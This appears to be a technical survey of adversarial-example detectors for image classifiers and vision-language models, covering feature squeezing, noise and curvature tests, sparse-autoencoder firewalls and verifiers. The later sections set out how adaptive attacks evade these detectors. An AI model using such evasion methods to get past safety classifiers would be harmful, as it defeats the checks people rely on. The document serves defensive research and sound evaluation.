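Zhang and colleagues' attack test rejects an input if a short attack can change its label. A sensitivity check is a looser version of this test that makes a small change to the input, measures how strongly the classifier's scores or internal features respond, and rejects the input if the response is unusual. Nobody has proved that such a check catches every label-changing input. However, it works with an existing classifier, and the designer can choose a target false alarm rate in advance.

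### The common recipe

Most sensitivity checks follow these steps:

1. Choose a small change T, such as blurring the image or adding noise.
2. Run the classifier on the input x and on the changed version T(x), and measure the response, for example r(x) = ‖f(T(x)) − f(x)‖₁. Here f is a list of scores, probabilities or internal features, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the differences.
3. Measure r on many clean images and choose a threshold that few of them exceed.
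4. Reject any input whose response is above the threshold.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, describe several earlier detectors with a formula of this kind.

For a false alarm rate of 5%, a designer with 1,000 clean images sets the threshold at the value that 50 of them exceed. This needs no adversarial examples, so the designer doesn't have to guess which attack to expect. But the threshold controls only false alarms, and only while later clean inputs resemble the calibration images. The detection rate depends on the attacker. With a guaranteed detector, by contrast, the proof rules out misses, but the false alarm rate depends on the data.

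Some designers replace the threshold with a small classifier trained on the responses of clean and adversarial images. This makes the detector depend more on the attacks in its training data.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the probability that a random adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a random clean image. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUC combines results from every threshold, so an operator can't work out from it how many attacks the detector catches at a tolerable false alarm rate.

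### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker many ways to alter them. Their detector removes some of this detail and checks whether the prediction changes. They used two kinds of "squeezer":

- **Reducing the colour depth** rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. With one bit per pixel, everything becomes black or white.
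- **Smoothing** makes pixels more alike. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated changes. Non-local smoothing averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

The detector compares the classifier's probabilities for the original and squeezed images and takes the largest ℓ1 difference over all the squeezers. If the classifier gives 90% cat and 10% dog before smoothing but 20% cat and 80% dog after it, the difference is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2.

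Rounding works best on handwritten digits, which are still readable in black and white. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0. Photographs need more levels, such as 16 levels spaced 17 brightness steps apart. Rounding to these levels removes a change of 8 steps in about half of the pixels but increases it to 17 steps in the rest, so the average change stays the same.

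Xu and colleagues tested the detector on eleven attacks that were not designed to evade it. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, it caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An accompanying note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports an accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. Xu and colleagues said the detector's robustness to adaptive attacks needed further study.

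### The noise test

Squeezing relies on a large change in the prediction. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses a smaller signal, the direction in which random noise moves the scores. Suppose an attack has changed a cat picture's label to dog. Adding noise partly undoes the attack, so the cat score tends to rise relative to the dog score. The noisy picture is usually still labelled dog, but the shift towards cat can reveal the attack.

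Let y be the predicted class and z any other class. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the score of z minus the score of y, for the input and for many noisy copies of it.
2. Average the change that the noise causes.
3. Subtract the average change for clean images of class y, and divide by the standard deviation of those changes. This is necessary because noise affects some pairs of classes more than others.
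4. Reject the input if the result reaches the threshold for any class z.

For example, the cat score might be 2 below the dog score on the received input and 0.5 below it on the average noisy copy, a change of 1.5. If clean dog pictures show an average change of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised change is (1.5 − 0.3)/0.4 = 3. This exceeds a threshold of 2.3, so the detector rejects the input. It can also suggest a corrected label by choosing the class whose standardised change exceeds its threshold by the most.

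Roth and colleagues explain the shift using the features in the network's last hidden layer. Each class score is a weighted sum of these features, so the most efficient attack moves them along the difference between two classes' weights. Noise moves an adversarial example's features back along that line, while a clean image's features tend to move in no particular direction. Adversarial examples are also much closer to their originals than to other images. For an ℓ∞ attack with radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the distance to the original averaged 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image.

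They tested the detector mainly on PGD, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet:

| Data | Network | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet | Five standard networks | 99.6–99.9% | 0.3–1.9% |

On the 7-layer network, it also caught 96.1% of examples from an ℓ2 version of PGD, with a false alarm rate of 1.0%. It caught 91.6% of examples from the ℓ2 CW attack, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%.

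Roth and colleagues also tried an attack that accounts for the noise by averaging each PGD step over 100 noisy copies of the input. Detection on the three CIFAR-10 networks fell to between 71.4% and 81.3%, with 2.8–4.5% false alarms. This means 18.7–28.6% of the attacks evaded the detector, although they write in their introduction that even an attacker who knows about the defence cannot evade it.

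### Whether adversarial examples lie close to the boundary

Many sensitivity checks assume that adversarial examples react more strongly to small changes because they lie close to the decision boundary. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, give a mathematical argument for this. They define an input's sensitivity as the ℓ2 length of the gradient of the classification loss, computed for the predicted class. With two classes and a margin m, this is

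‖∇m‖ / (1 + eᵐ).

At the boundary, m is zero and the sensitivity is half the gradient of the margin. At a margin of 5, it is less than 1% of that gradient. Attacks that search for the smallest successful ℓ2 change tend to stop soon after crossing the boundary, so the inputs they produce should be highly sensitive. This argument assumes that the margin is about equally steep around clean and adversarial inputs.

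Li and colleagues found clear separation between clean images and ℓ2 adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but none for ℓ∞ attacks. They suggest that ℓ∞ attacks often end far from the boundary because they don't minimise the ℓ2 length of the change.

Roth and colleagues' measurements also contradict the general assumption. They used DeepFool to estimate the ℓ2 distance to the nearest boundary on CIFAR-10. The mean was 0.37 for adversarial examples and 0.27 for natural images, so the natural images were slightly closer. On average, the label changed 43% of the way along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial example. If the boundary were flat, the adversarial example would be 57/43, or 1.33, times as far from it as the original, which is close to the measured ratio of 0.37/0.27, or 1.37.

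The findings are compatible because the attacks stop in different places. Suppose an input is a single number x, and the dog score minus the cat score is 10x. The boundary is at x = 0, and the original input, a cat, is at x = −0.3. An attacker moves the input to the right. The table shows four measurements for different stopping points. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the last column counts steps of 0.04 towards the boundary.

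| Input | Position | Margin | Loss gradient | Noisy copies with another label | Steps to change the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.30 | 3.0 | 0.47 | 7% | 8 |
| Attack stops just past the boundary | 0.02 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 46% | 1 |
| Attack stops as far past it as the original was before it | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.47 | 7% | 8 |
| Attack uses a full radius of 0.8 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.07 | 0.6% | 13 |

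A detector that rejects sensitive inputs would catch the attack that stops at 0.02. The attack that stops at 0.50 looks less sensitive than the original, so only a detector that rejects unusually stable inputs could catch it. The attack that stops at 0.30 matches the original on all four measurements. The attacker needs a radius of 0.6 to reach that point, twice the original's distance from the boundary.

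Common attacks differ in this way. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. PGD keeps increasing the loss as far as the radius allows. CW has a confidence setting, described in the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, and raising it makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by a larger margin. The attacker can therefore choose how sensitive the resulting input will be.

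Published detection rates also depend on the attack. Roth and colleagues cite results on CIFAR-10 in which the best combination of squeezers caught 100% of ℓ2 CW examples but only 55% of ℓ∞ PGD examples, both with under 5% false alarms. Their own noise test detects strong attacks better than weak ones. When they weakened PGD by using a smaller radius or randomly removing parts of the perturbation, the attack's success rate and the detection rate both fell. A high detection rate on one attack is therefore weak evidence about the rate on another, even when both use the same norm and radius.

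A detector can take more measurements on real images than in the one-dimensional example, because it can compare many directions and classes. An attacker might be unable to match all of these measurements at once.

### Counting steps to the boundary

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to make this harder for the attacker by rejecting both unusually sensitive and unusually stable inputs. They observed that natural images usually keep their label under random noise, yet a gradient attack can change it in very few steps. Their detector makes three measurements:

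- the ℓ1 change in the classifier's probabilities when it adds Gaussian noise;
- the number of PGD steps needed to reach a chosen other class;
- the number of PGD steps needed to reach any other class.

It rejects the input if any of these is too large. This is the opposite of A²D, the attack-based detector in the previous section, which rejects inputs that need unusually little change.

Yu and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-101 network. Examples from an attack that ignored the detector took about as few steps to relabel as natural images, but noise changed their probabilities much more. They then added a term rewarding stability under noise to the attack's loss. They also aimed for natural-looking probabilities by swapping those of the original and target classes, because an overconfident prediction tends to change more under noise.

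After about 100 steps, examples from this attack began to pass the noise test, and from then on they also needed more steps to reach another class. By step 400 of the attack, the middle 40% of those step counts for adversarial examples barely overlapped with the middle 40% for natural images. The adversarial examples had become stable under noise by moving deeper into the wrong class.

For the full test, the attacker also has to keep the step count low. The count is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so Yu and colleagues had the attack search for inputs that a single gradient step would move into another class. In the worst case, the detector caught 49% of adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 20% of clean images. Yu and colleagues report that earlier detectors caught none under the same conditions. This is a real improvement, but both error rates are still high.

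Natural images can be close to a boundary and yet stable under noise, which Yu and colleagues call almost paradoxical. The flat-boundary formula from earlier in the report shows that the two are compatible, since random noise mostly moves an image along the boundary. But if every boundary were flat, both tests would measure the same distance, and together they would accept any input within a certain range of distances. An attacker could then aim for that range. The combined test can do better only where boundaries around adversarial examples are shaped differently from those around natural images.

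The step-count check also relies on the classifier being easy to attack. In a network trained for robustness, clean images are further from the decision boundaries and need more steps, so the counts would probably separate clean and adversarial inputs less well.

Wu and colleagues used the direction of an attack step instead of the number of steps. Their detector works as follows:

1. Take one attack step from the input towards a chosen class, and record how the network's features change.
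2. Make one random change to the input, then repeat the attack step from there.
3. Find the most similar clean image with the same predicted label, and take the same attack step from it.
4. Compare the directions of the three feature changes.
5. Repeat this for the most probable classes, and give all the angles to a trained classifier.

The three directions tend to agree for clean images and differ more for adversarial examples, partly because the adversarial input comes from a different class than the clean image in step 3. Checking more than four classes brought little further improvement.

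Wu and colleagues tested the detector against five attacks: FGSM (a one-step gradient attack), PGD, CW, Boundary (which uses only the classifier's decisions) and ADef (which deforms the image). The mean AUC was 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on ImageNet. The detector needs only one random change per input, whereas the noise test averages over many. However, the designer has to train the detector on adversarial examples.

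### The sign of the curvature

The curvature detector of Fawzi and colleagues uses the shape of the boundary rather than its distance. On average, the boundary near a natural image curves away from the image, so it curves around an adversarial example that has just crossed it. If the dog region is a disc of radius R, the curvature of its edge is −1/R when measured from a cat picture just outside and +1/R after an attack moves the picture just inside.

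On CIFAR-10, the sign of the average curvature over all directions along the boundary correctly identified 97% of original images and 96% of perturbed ones for LeNet. For Network in Network, the figures were 94% and 93%.

Computing the curvature in every direction takes too long for large images, so Fawzi and colleagues used an approximation:

1. Draw random directions v of length 1.
2. For each direction and each other class, estimate the boundary's curvature from the second derivatives of the difference between the two class scores. Do this at the input itself, on the assumption that the boundary is close.
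3. Average the results, and reject the input if the average reaches a threshold near zero.

The program never has to store the full matrix of second derivatives, because it needs only the product of the matrix with each v.

The ImageNet tests of this version used GoogLeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-19, with adversarial examples made by DeepFool. With the best threshold, detection accuracy was above 95% on GoogLeNet. Choosing the class with the highest positive curvature also recovered the original label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

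DeepFool is the most favourable attack for this detector because it stops close to the boundary. When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by 2 and by 5, detection on GoogLeNet became less accurate. They recommended combining the method with detectors that work better on large changes. An attacker with a larger radius could also cross the boundary where it is flat or bends the other way, a case they did not test.

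### A twin classifier

The sensitivity inconsistency detector, published in 2021, changes the classifier instead of the image. It uses a twin of the classifier that learns the same task from wavelet-transformed images, in which coarse shapes are separated from finer details at several scales. Because the twin learns from a different representation, its decision boundaries are in slightly different places.

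The premise of this check is that adversarial examples are more sensitive than clean images to small shifts in the boundary. A clean image should get similar scores from both classifiers. An adversarial example made for the original classifier may have crossed only that classifier's boundary, so the two sets of scores disagree. The check works best when the attack stops close to the boundary or ignores the second classifier. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues later evaded this detector and three others that had also been unbroken, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021).

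### Feature attributions and image statistics

A feature attribution gives each pixel a number for how much it affects the classifier's output. The simplest version uses the size of the gradient at that pixel. An attack can change the map of these numbers even if the picture looks the same, so a detector can look for unusual maps, or for disagreement between maps from different layers or methods.

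Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise adversarial examples from the gradient map of the classifier's loss. Since these maps didn't separate ℓ∞ examples from clean images, they trained a second network on the pixels and used whichever network was more confident. They tested the pair on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 20 classes of ImageNet, against FGSM, DeepFool, PGD, CW and DDN (an efficient ℓ2 attack). The AUC was above 98% for most of these attacks.

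They also used the detector's own gradients to find the pixels that mattered most to its decision. Setting the top 5% of these pixels to zero reduced the success rate of DeepFool examples from 100% to 63.7%. Setting the top 10% to zero reduced it only to 78.0%, because the image lost too much information that the classifier needs.

The detector in *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics of the image without using the classifier it protects. They describe the image's high-frequency content, the strength and direction of its brightness changes, its edges and texture, and its overall difference from a set of normal images. A separate small trained classifier then uses these statistics to decide whether the image is adversarial.

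They tested it on FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Accuracy was 97.8–99.75% on attacks from the training data and 86.17–99.6% on others. But without access to the classifier, such a detector cannot determine whether an alteration has changed the label. It detects traces of the attack program, which an attacker might remove while keeping the wrong label.

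### Detectors that read internal features

After Metzen and colleagues' 2017 detector, other designers used a classifier's internal features in several different ways:

- **Density and dropout.** A detector called Artifacts checks whether an input's features lie in a region where clean images are common. It also runs the network several times with different units randomly switched off, which designers call dropout, and measures how much the output varies. It rejects inputs with low density or high variation.
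- **Dense layer analysis.** This 2020 detector trains a second classifier on the activations of the network's fully connected layers. Its designers tested five attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the lowest accuracy on any of them was 73.9%.
- **Honeypots.** During training, the designer plants patterns that strongly affect the network's answer, for example small squares at random positions. Attack programs tend to find these patterns, and the detector rejects inputs whose activations resemble the ones the patterns produce. The designers reported an attack success rate of 2% on CIFAR-10.

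Dense layer analysis and honeypots were also among the detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues later evaded.

### Sparse autoencoders

Some detectors from 2026 protect vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Such a model can describe a picture in free-form text, so an attack may have no fixed label to change. Instead, the attacker tries to make the model describe something that isn't in the picture.

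*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert another network's activations into a long list of features, most of them zero, and to reconstruct the activations from that list. The one in SAEgis has 32,768 features, at most 64 of which are active for each part of the image. The researchers trained it on 500,000 samples and attached it to Qwen2.5-VL, a model with three billion parameters.

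The designer then needs some clean and adversarial images to find the features that respond to attacks. For each image, a feature's score is its highest activation multiplied by log(1 + the number of image parts where it is active). The detector keeps the 256 features whose average score rises most from clean to adversarial images. For a new image, it calculates the average number of these features active per image part and rejects the image if that average is above a threshold.

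The researchers set this threshold so that 2 of 100 clean images would exceed it. With so few images, sampling error alone could put the true false alarm rate between about 1% and 6%.

The tests covered three attacks, SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which make adversarial images using other models and rely on those images to fool the target too. The images came from a medical collection and two collections of everyday pictures, NIPS17 and LLaVA. The table shows results against FOA-Attack for the best version of the detector, which combines autoencoders at three layers. The false alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall, with 100 clean and 100 adversarial test images.

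| Images used for design | Test images | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | NIPS17 | 100% | 1% |
| Medical | Medical | 92% | 5% |
| NIPS17 | Medical | 92% | 1% |
| LLaVA | Medical | 93% | 2% |
| Medical | NIPS17 | 100% | 22% |
| Medical | LLaVA | 99% | 16% |

When the designers calibrated the detector on medical images and tested it on everyday ones, its false alarm rate was around ten times the target. A version with a single autoencoder did even worse in one test, with a false alarm rate of about 41% when it was calibrated on LLaVA and tested on medical images with SSA-CWA. The clean medical images activated more of the chosen features than the clean LLaVA images had, so the threshold was too low.

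SAEgis was still more reliable than a simpler detector that compares the model's raw activations with the averages for clean and adversarial images. A single-layer version of the simpler detector rejected every clean image when it was calibrated on medical images and tested with M-Attack on LLaVA. But on images from the same collection, a three-layer version did slightly better than SAEgis on average.

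Changing the attack caused misses instead of false alarms. With features chosen using SSA-CWA, the single-autoencoder version caught only 28–58% of examples from the other two attacks. The three-layer version caught 90–99%, mainly because features in the model's earliest layer respond to all three attacks. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

### Response profiles

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) combines internal features with a sensitivity check. It uses models similar to CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text. The detector compares each image with 70 general descriptions in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarises the matches in 43 numbers. Some of these measure how strongly the image matches each category, whether related descriptions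 get similar scores, and how far the pattern of scores differs from that of clean images.

It also shifts the image, blurs it or slightly changes its contrast, and measures how much the matches change. A small trained network then uses all 43 numbers to decide whether to reject the image.

The sensitivity measurements were the most useful addition. On CIFAR-10 with PGD and 5% false alarms, the detector caught 74.1% of adversarial examples using the category numbers alone. Adding the comparison of related descriptions raised this to 84.0%, and adding sensitivity instead raised it to 88.3%. With everything included, it caught 92.9%. The three changed versions of each image slowed the detector to about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a check of the model's confidence.

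Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector against PGD, CW, AutoAttack, MI-FGSM (a gradient attack with momentum) and Flow (which bends the image), on three datasets and three models. When they trained and tested the detector on the same attack, the AUC was between 91.0% and nearly 100%. When they trained it only on PGD, the AUC for the other attacks was 90.1–99.8%.

The confidence check had a higher AUC than the new detector for four of the five attacks on Tiny-ImageNet with the ViT-B/16 model. But its results varied much more, falling as low as 58.3% for the CW attack on STL-10.

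Unlike the SAEgis tests, this study also included attacks optimised to evade the detector. With ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 98.9–99.9% for the ordinary PGD, CW and Flow attacks, but the mean fell to 79.3% for the detector-aware versions. On STL-10, the mean for the detector-aware versions was 83.8%. Four detectors that measure how far an image's features lie from those of clean images did worse against these attacks, with means of 65.6–69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.8–75.2% on STL-10.

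## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Most of the detection rates in the previous section came from attacks that ignored the detector. Such a rate is an average over the images that one attack program produces. An attacker who knows about the detector can use a different program, so a detector is secure only if no input within ε of the original both changes the label and evades the detector.

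Suppose there are 10,000 label-changing inputs within ε of an image, and the detector rejects 9,900 of them. If an attacker picks one of the 10,000 at random, the detector catches it 99% of the time. But an attacker who knows the detector can search for one of the 100 inputs it accepts. If the same is true around every image, the detection rate is 99% against the first attacker and could be 0% against the second.

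### Ten detectors that failed in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, mainly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first used their own CW attack without adapting it to any detector, and six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed. Metzen and colleagues' detector, for example, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks, but only 81% of CW examples on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 28%.

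They then adapted the attack to each detector by writing a loss function that is low only when the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector accepts the input. This defeated all ten. They measured how much protection each detector added by how much larger the attack's average ℓ2 change had to be:

| Detector | Data | Change needed without it | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
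| Separate network that reads pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads internal features | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of internal features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Only the changes in the last two rows were large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector forced the attacker to make a change of 1.1, about five times as large, but the change was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

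The first adapted attack on the dropout detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The attack's loss function varied so much in size that gradient descent made little progress. With a better loss function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after the first attack would have wrongly concluded that the detector was fairly robust.

The study also examined properties that researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples. One detector used principal components, which are the directions in which a set of images varies, ranked from most variation to least. Adversarial MNIST digits put unusual weight on the lowest-ranked components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around each digit. Border pixels are almost always zero in clean digits, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. An attacker could leave the border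 alone. Carlini and Wagner also found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

Another detector was based on the assumption that an adversarial example's internal features lie where clean images are rare. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of adversarial examples were in a denser region than their originals. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

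### A sound evaluation

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected advice on testing defences. For a detector, the evaluation has six steps:

1. State the norm, the radius ε and what the attacker knows. Without these, nobody can refute the claim. An evaluator who gets past the detector only with a larger change hasn't refuted it either.
2. Give the attack access to the whole system, including the detector's score and threshold.
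3. Search within ε for inputs that change the label and that the detector accepts. An input that meets only one of these conditions is not a success.
4. Confirm that the search is working.
5. Repeat the test with different kinds of attack, and test other norms separately.
6. Report the detection rate at fixed false alarm rates, along with the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

The fourth step is necessary because a failed search gives the same result as a strong detector. Several checks can reveal a failed search. Allowing a larger change to the image should never make the attack less successful, and a large enough change should let it succeed on every image. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step. Doubling the number of steps should make little difference. If it makes a large difference, the original search stopped too early.

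The evaluator should also try random noise and attacks that don't use gradients. These should almost never succeed on an image where the gradient attack fails. If they do, the gradients are probably misleading. This happened with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that makes a network's scores jump erratically as the input changes. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced that to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the input at each step.

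In the fifth step, running several nearly identical attacks adds little. The evaluator should also combine the results image by image, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. Suppose two attacks each get past the detector on 40 of 100 images, with 10 images in common. Reporting only the better attack gives a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 70%.

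If a detector uses random numbers, the evaluator should submit the same input many times. Tramèr and colleagues tested one randomised defence that mislabelled unaltered images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the label was wrong.

For the last step, Carlini and Wagner suggest giving at least the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

Even a careful evaluation gives only an upper limit on how well a detector would do against the best possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues discuss this problem for a defence that partly survived their tests. The defence has a separate detector for each class, trained to reject altered images of other classes. Its designers had tested it with an attack that raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, but only the predicted class's detector decides whether the system accepts the input. With a corrected attack,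 at a 5% false-alarm rate, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another. More steps and ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, which is good evidence that the search had nearly reached its limit.

### The noise test

Roth and colleagues tried to evade their own noise test by averaging each attack step over noisy copies of the image, but the test still caught at least 71.4% of the examples. Tramèr and colleagues explain why this attack was too weak. In effect, the test rejects an input if noise reduces the predicted class's lead over another class by an unusually large amount.

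Suppose a clean image has a lead of 6, and noise reduces it to 5.5, for a difference of 0.5. PGD pushes the lead as high as it can, perhaps to 20, and noise then reduces it to 12, for a difference of 8. CW stops just past the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1, and noise reduces it to −3, for a difference of 3.1. The test catches both attacks. Averaging over noisy copies during PGD makes the example more stable under noise, but its lead on the input itself is still abnormally large.

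Tramèr and colleagues instead designed the attack to match the scores of a clean image from another class. With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the noise test caught 17% of these examples. A version with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because each added kind required looser thresholds to keep false alarms down. When the attack also averaged over noisy copies, the test caught none.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently developed a similar attack. They tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same radius, and set the detector's false alarm rate at 5%:

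| Detector | Attack | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Noise test | Ignores the detector | 99.9% |
| Noise test | Averages over noisy copies | 48.8% |
| Noise test | Imitates clean images' scores | 2.2% |
| Network trained on the imitation attack | Imitates clean images' scores | 62.7% |
| Network trained on the imitation attack | Targets this network | 1.7% |
| Network retrained over 25 rounds | Imitates clean images' scores | 83.1% |
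| Network retrained over 25 rounds | Targets the final network | 2.9% |

The second row shows how misleading a poorly chosen adaptive attack can be. When the test used stronger noise, it caught even more of the same attack's examples (88.2%), yet the imitation attack evaded it completely.

The last four rows show that retraining didn't help. In each of the 25 rounds, Hosseini and colleagues attacked the current detector and trained it on the resulting examples. The final detector recognised the older attack well, but a new attack still evaded it. They conclude that a detector cannot rely on a classifier's scores to identify adversarial examples. But their evidence comes from an ordinary classifier. Tramèr and colleagues point out that another image's scores are harder to imitate on an adversarially trained network, and they leave open how well the noise test would work there.

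### The step-count test

Yu and colleagues' detector rejects inputs that are too sensitive to noise or that need too many attack steps to change class. In their own worst-case test, it still caught 49% of adversarial examples.

Their adaptive attack combined four goals in one loss function, which is hard to minimise because progress on one goal can undo progress on another. Tramèr and colleagues replaced it with a simpler search. They first made an adversarial example deep inside the wrong class, where it was stable under noise but too far from the boundary. They then moved it in a straight line back towards the original input. The line often contained a point stable enough to pass the noise check and close enough to the boundary to pass the step count.

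This search reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples. The acceptable range was sometimes so narrow that checking 1,000 evenly spaced points missed it, so the attack used binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval.

Another weakness of the published detector was in its code, which counted steps using a version of PGD that didn't standardise the size of each step, so the count was a poor measure of distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD, but they did not test that version.

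### Keeping two attack goals from interfering

An attack on a detector must make the classifier mislabel an input and the detector accept it. The usual method combines a loss for each goal into a weighted sum. If the weight is poorly chosen, the search may keep lowering the detector's score long after the detector would accept the input, while the label is still correct. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses up its allowed change on a goal it has already met.

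Bryniarski and colleagues avoided the problem by pursuing only one goal at each step. If the label is still correct, the step pushes the input toward a wrong label. If the label is already wrong, the step lowers the detector's score. A second version also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. Suppose the best step for changing the label is (2, 1), and the detector's score rises fastest in the direction (1, 0). Removing the part along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), which still helps change the label but leaves the detector's score almost unchanged.

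They tested the method on four detectors that nobody had fully broken. Three appeared in the previous section, and the fourth looks for unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels, a technique originally used to find hidden messages in images. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the input a specific wrong label, chosen at random, and the detector accepted the input. The table shows the better of the two versions in each case.

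| Detector | Success reported by designers | Success at ε = 0.01, 5% false alarms | Success at ε = 8/255, 5% false alarms | Success at ε = 8/255, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

At the 50% false alarm rate in the last column, a detector rejects half of all clean images and would be useless in practice. Even with a threshold this strict, the sensitivity inconsistency detector let through 98% of the attacks. The attacks on the three CIFAR-10 detectors took a few minutes each on one graphics processor, and the attack on the fourth, an ImageNet detector, took a few hours.

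The result for the fourth detector is slightly weaker evidence than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild the detector, and trained a small neural network in place of the original's group of simpler classifiers.

Neither version of the attack was always better. Against dense layer analysis at the smaller radius, the simple version succeeded 83% of the time and the other version succeeded 37% of the time. Against honeypots with a 50% false alarm rate, the simple version succeeded only about half the time, while the other version succeeded 93% of the time. An evaluator who tried only one version could have overestimated a detector. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against reusing their attack without adapting it.

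### A verifier trained against adaptive attacks

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) presents a detector trained from the start against attacks that target it. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attack searches for inputs that fool the classifier and also stop the verifier from giving the correct label. The verifier then learns to label these inputs correctly. In use, the system rejects an input if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the classifier predicted.

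The evaluation follows most of the steps above. For each attack, Vashagh and Razavi-Far collected 1,000 adversarial examples that gave a chosen wrong label within the stated radius, and they repeated the experiment with three separately trained systems. The table shows the average share of these examples that the verifier accepted:

| Data | False alarms | Missed, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | Missed, ℓ2 radius 3.0 |
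|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 5.1% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 5.3% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The ℓ∞ column is for PGD, the kind of attack used to train the verifier. The ℓ2 attack, a version of CW, was not used in training.

The ℓ∞ results are much better than those of simpler detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four detectors based on the classifier's confidence or internal features, targeting each detector's own score, and the detectors missed 97–100% of the examples. The improvement came from the adaptive training, and removing it in one comparison on CIFAR-10 raised the share of missed examples from 53.8% to 99.8%. The verifier takes about 0.4 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image.

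The verifier still misses more than half of the attacks it was trained to detect, and the true miss rate could be higher because each attack aimed for one particular wrong label. An attacker who accepts any wrong label could try all nine on each image and would need only one to get past the verifier.

Two other ℓ∞ attacks gave almost the same results as PGD, between 57.1% and 57.5% on CIFAR-10. One is a variant of PGD and the other finishes with PGD steps, so their agreement is only partly reassuring, and a different kind of search might find adversarial inputs that these attacks miss.

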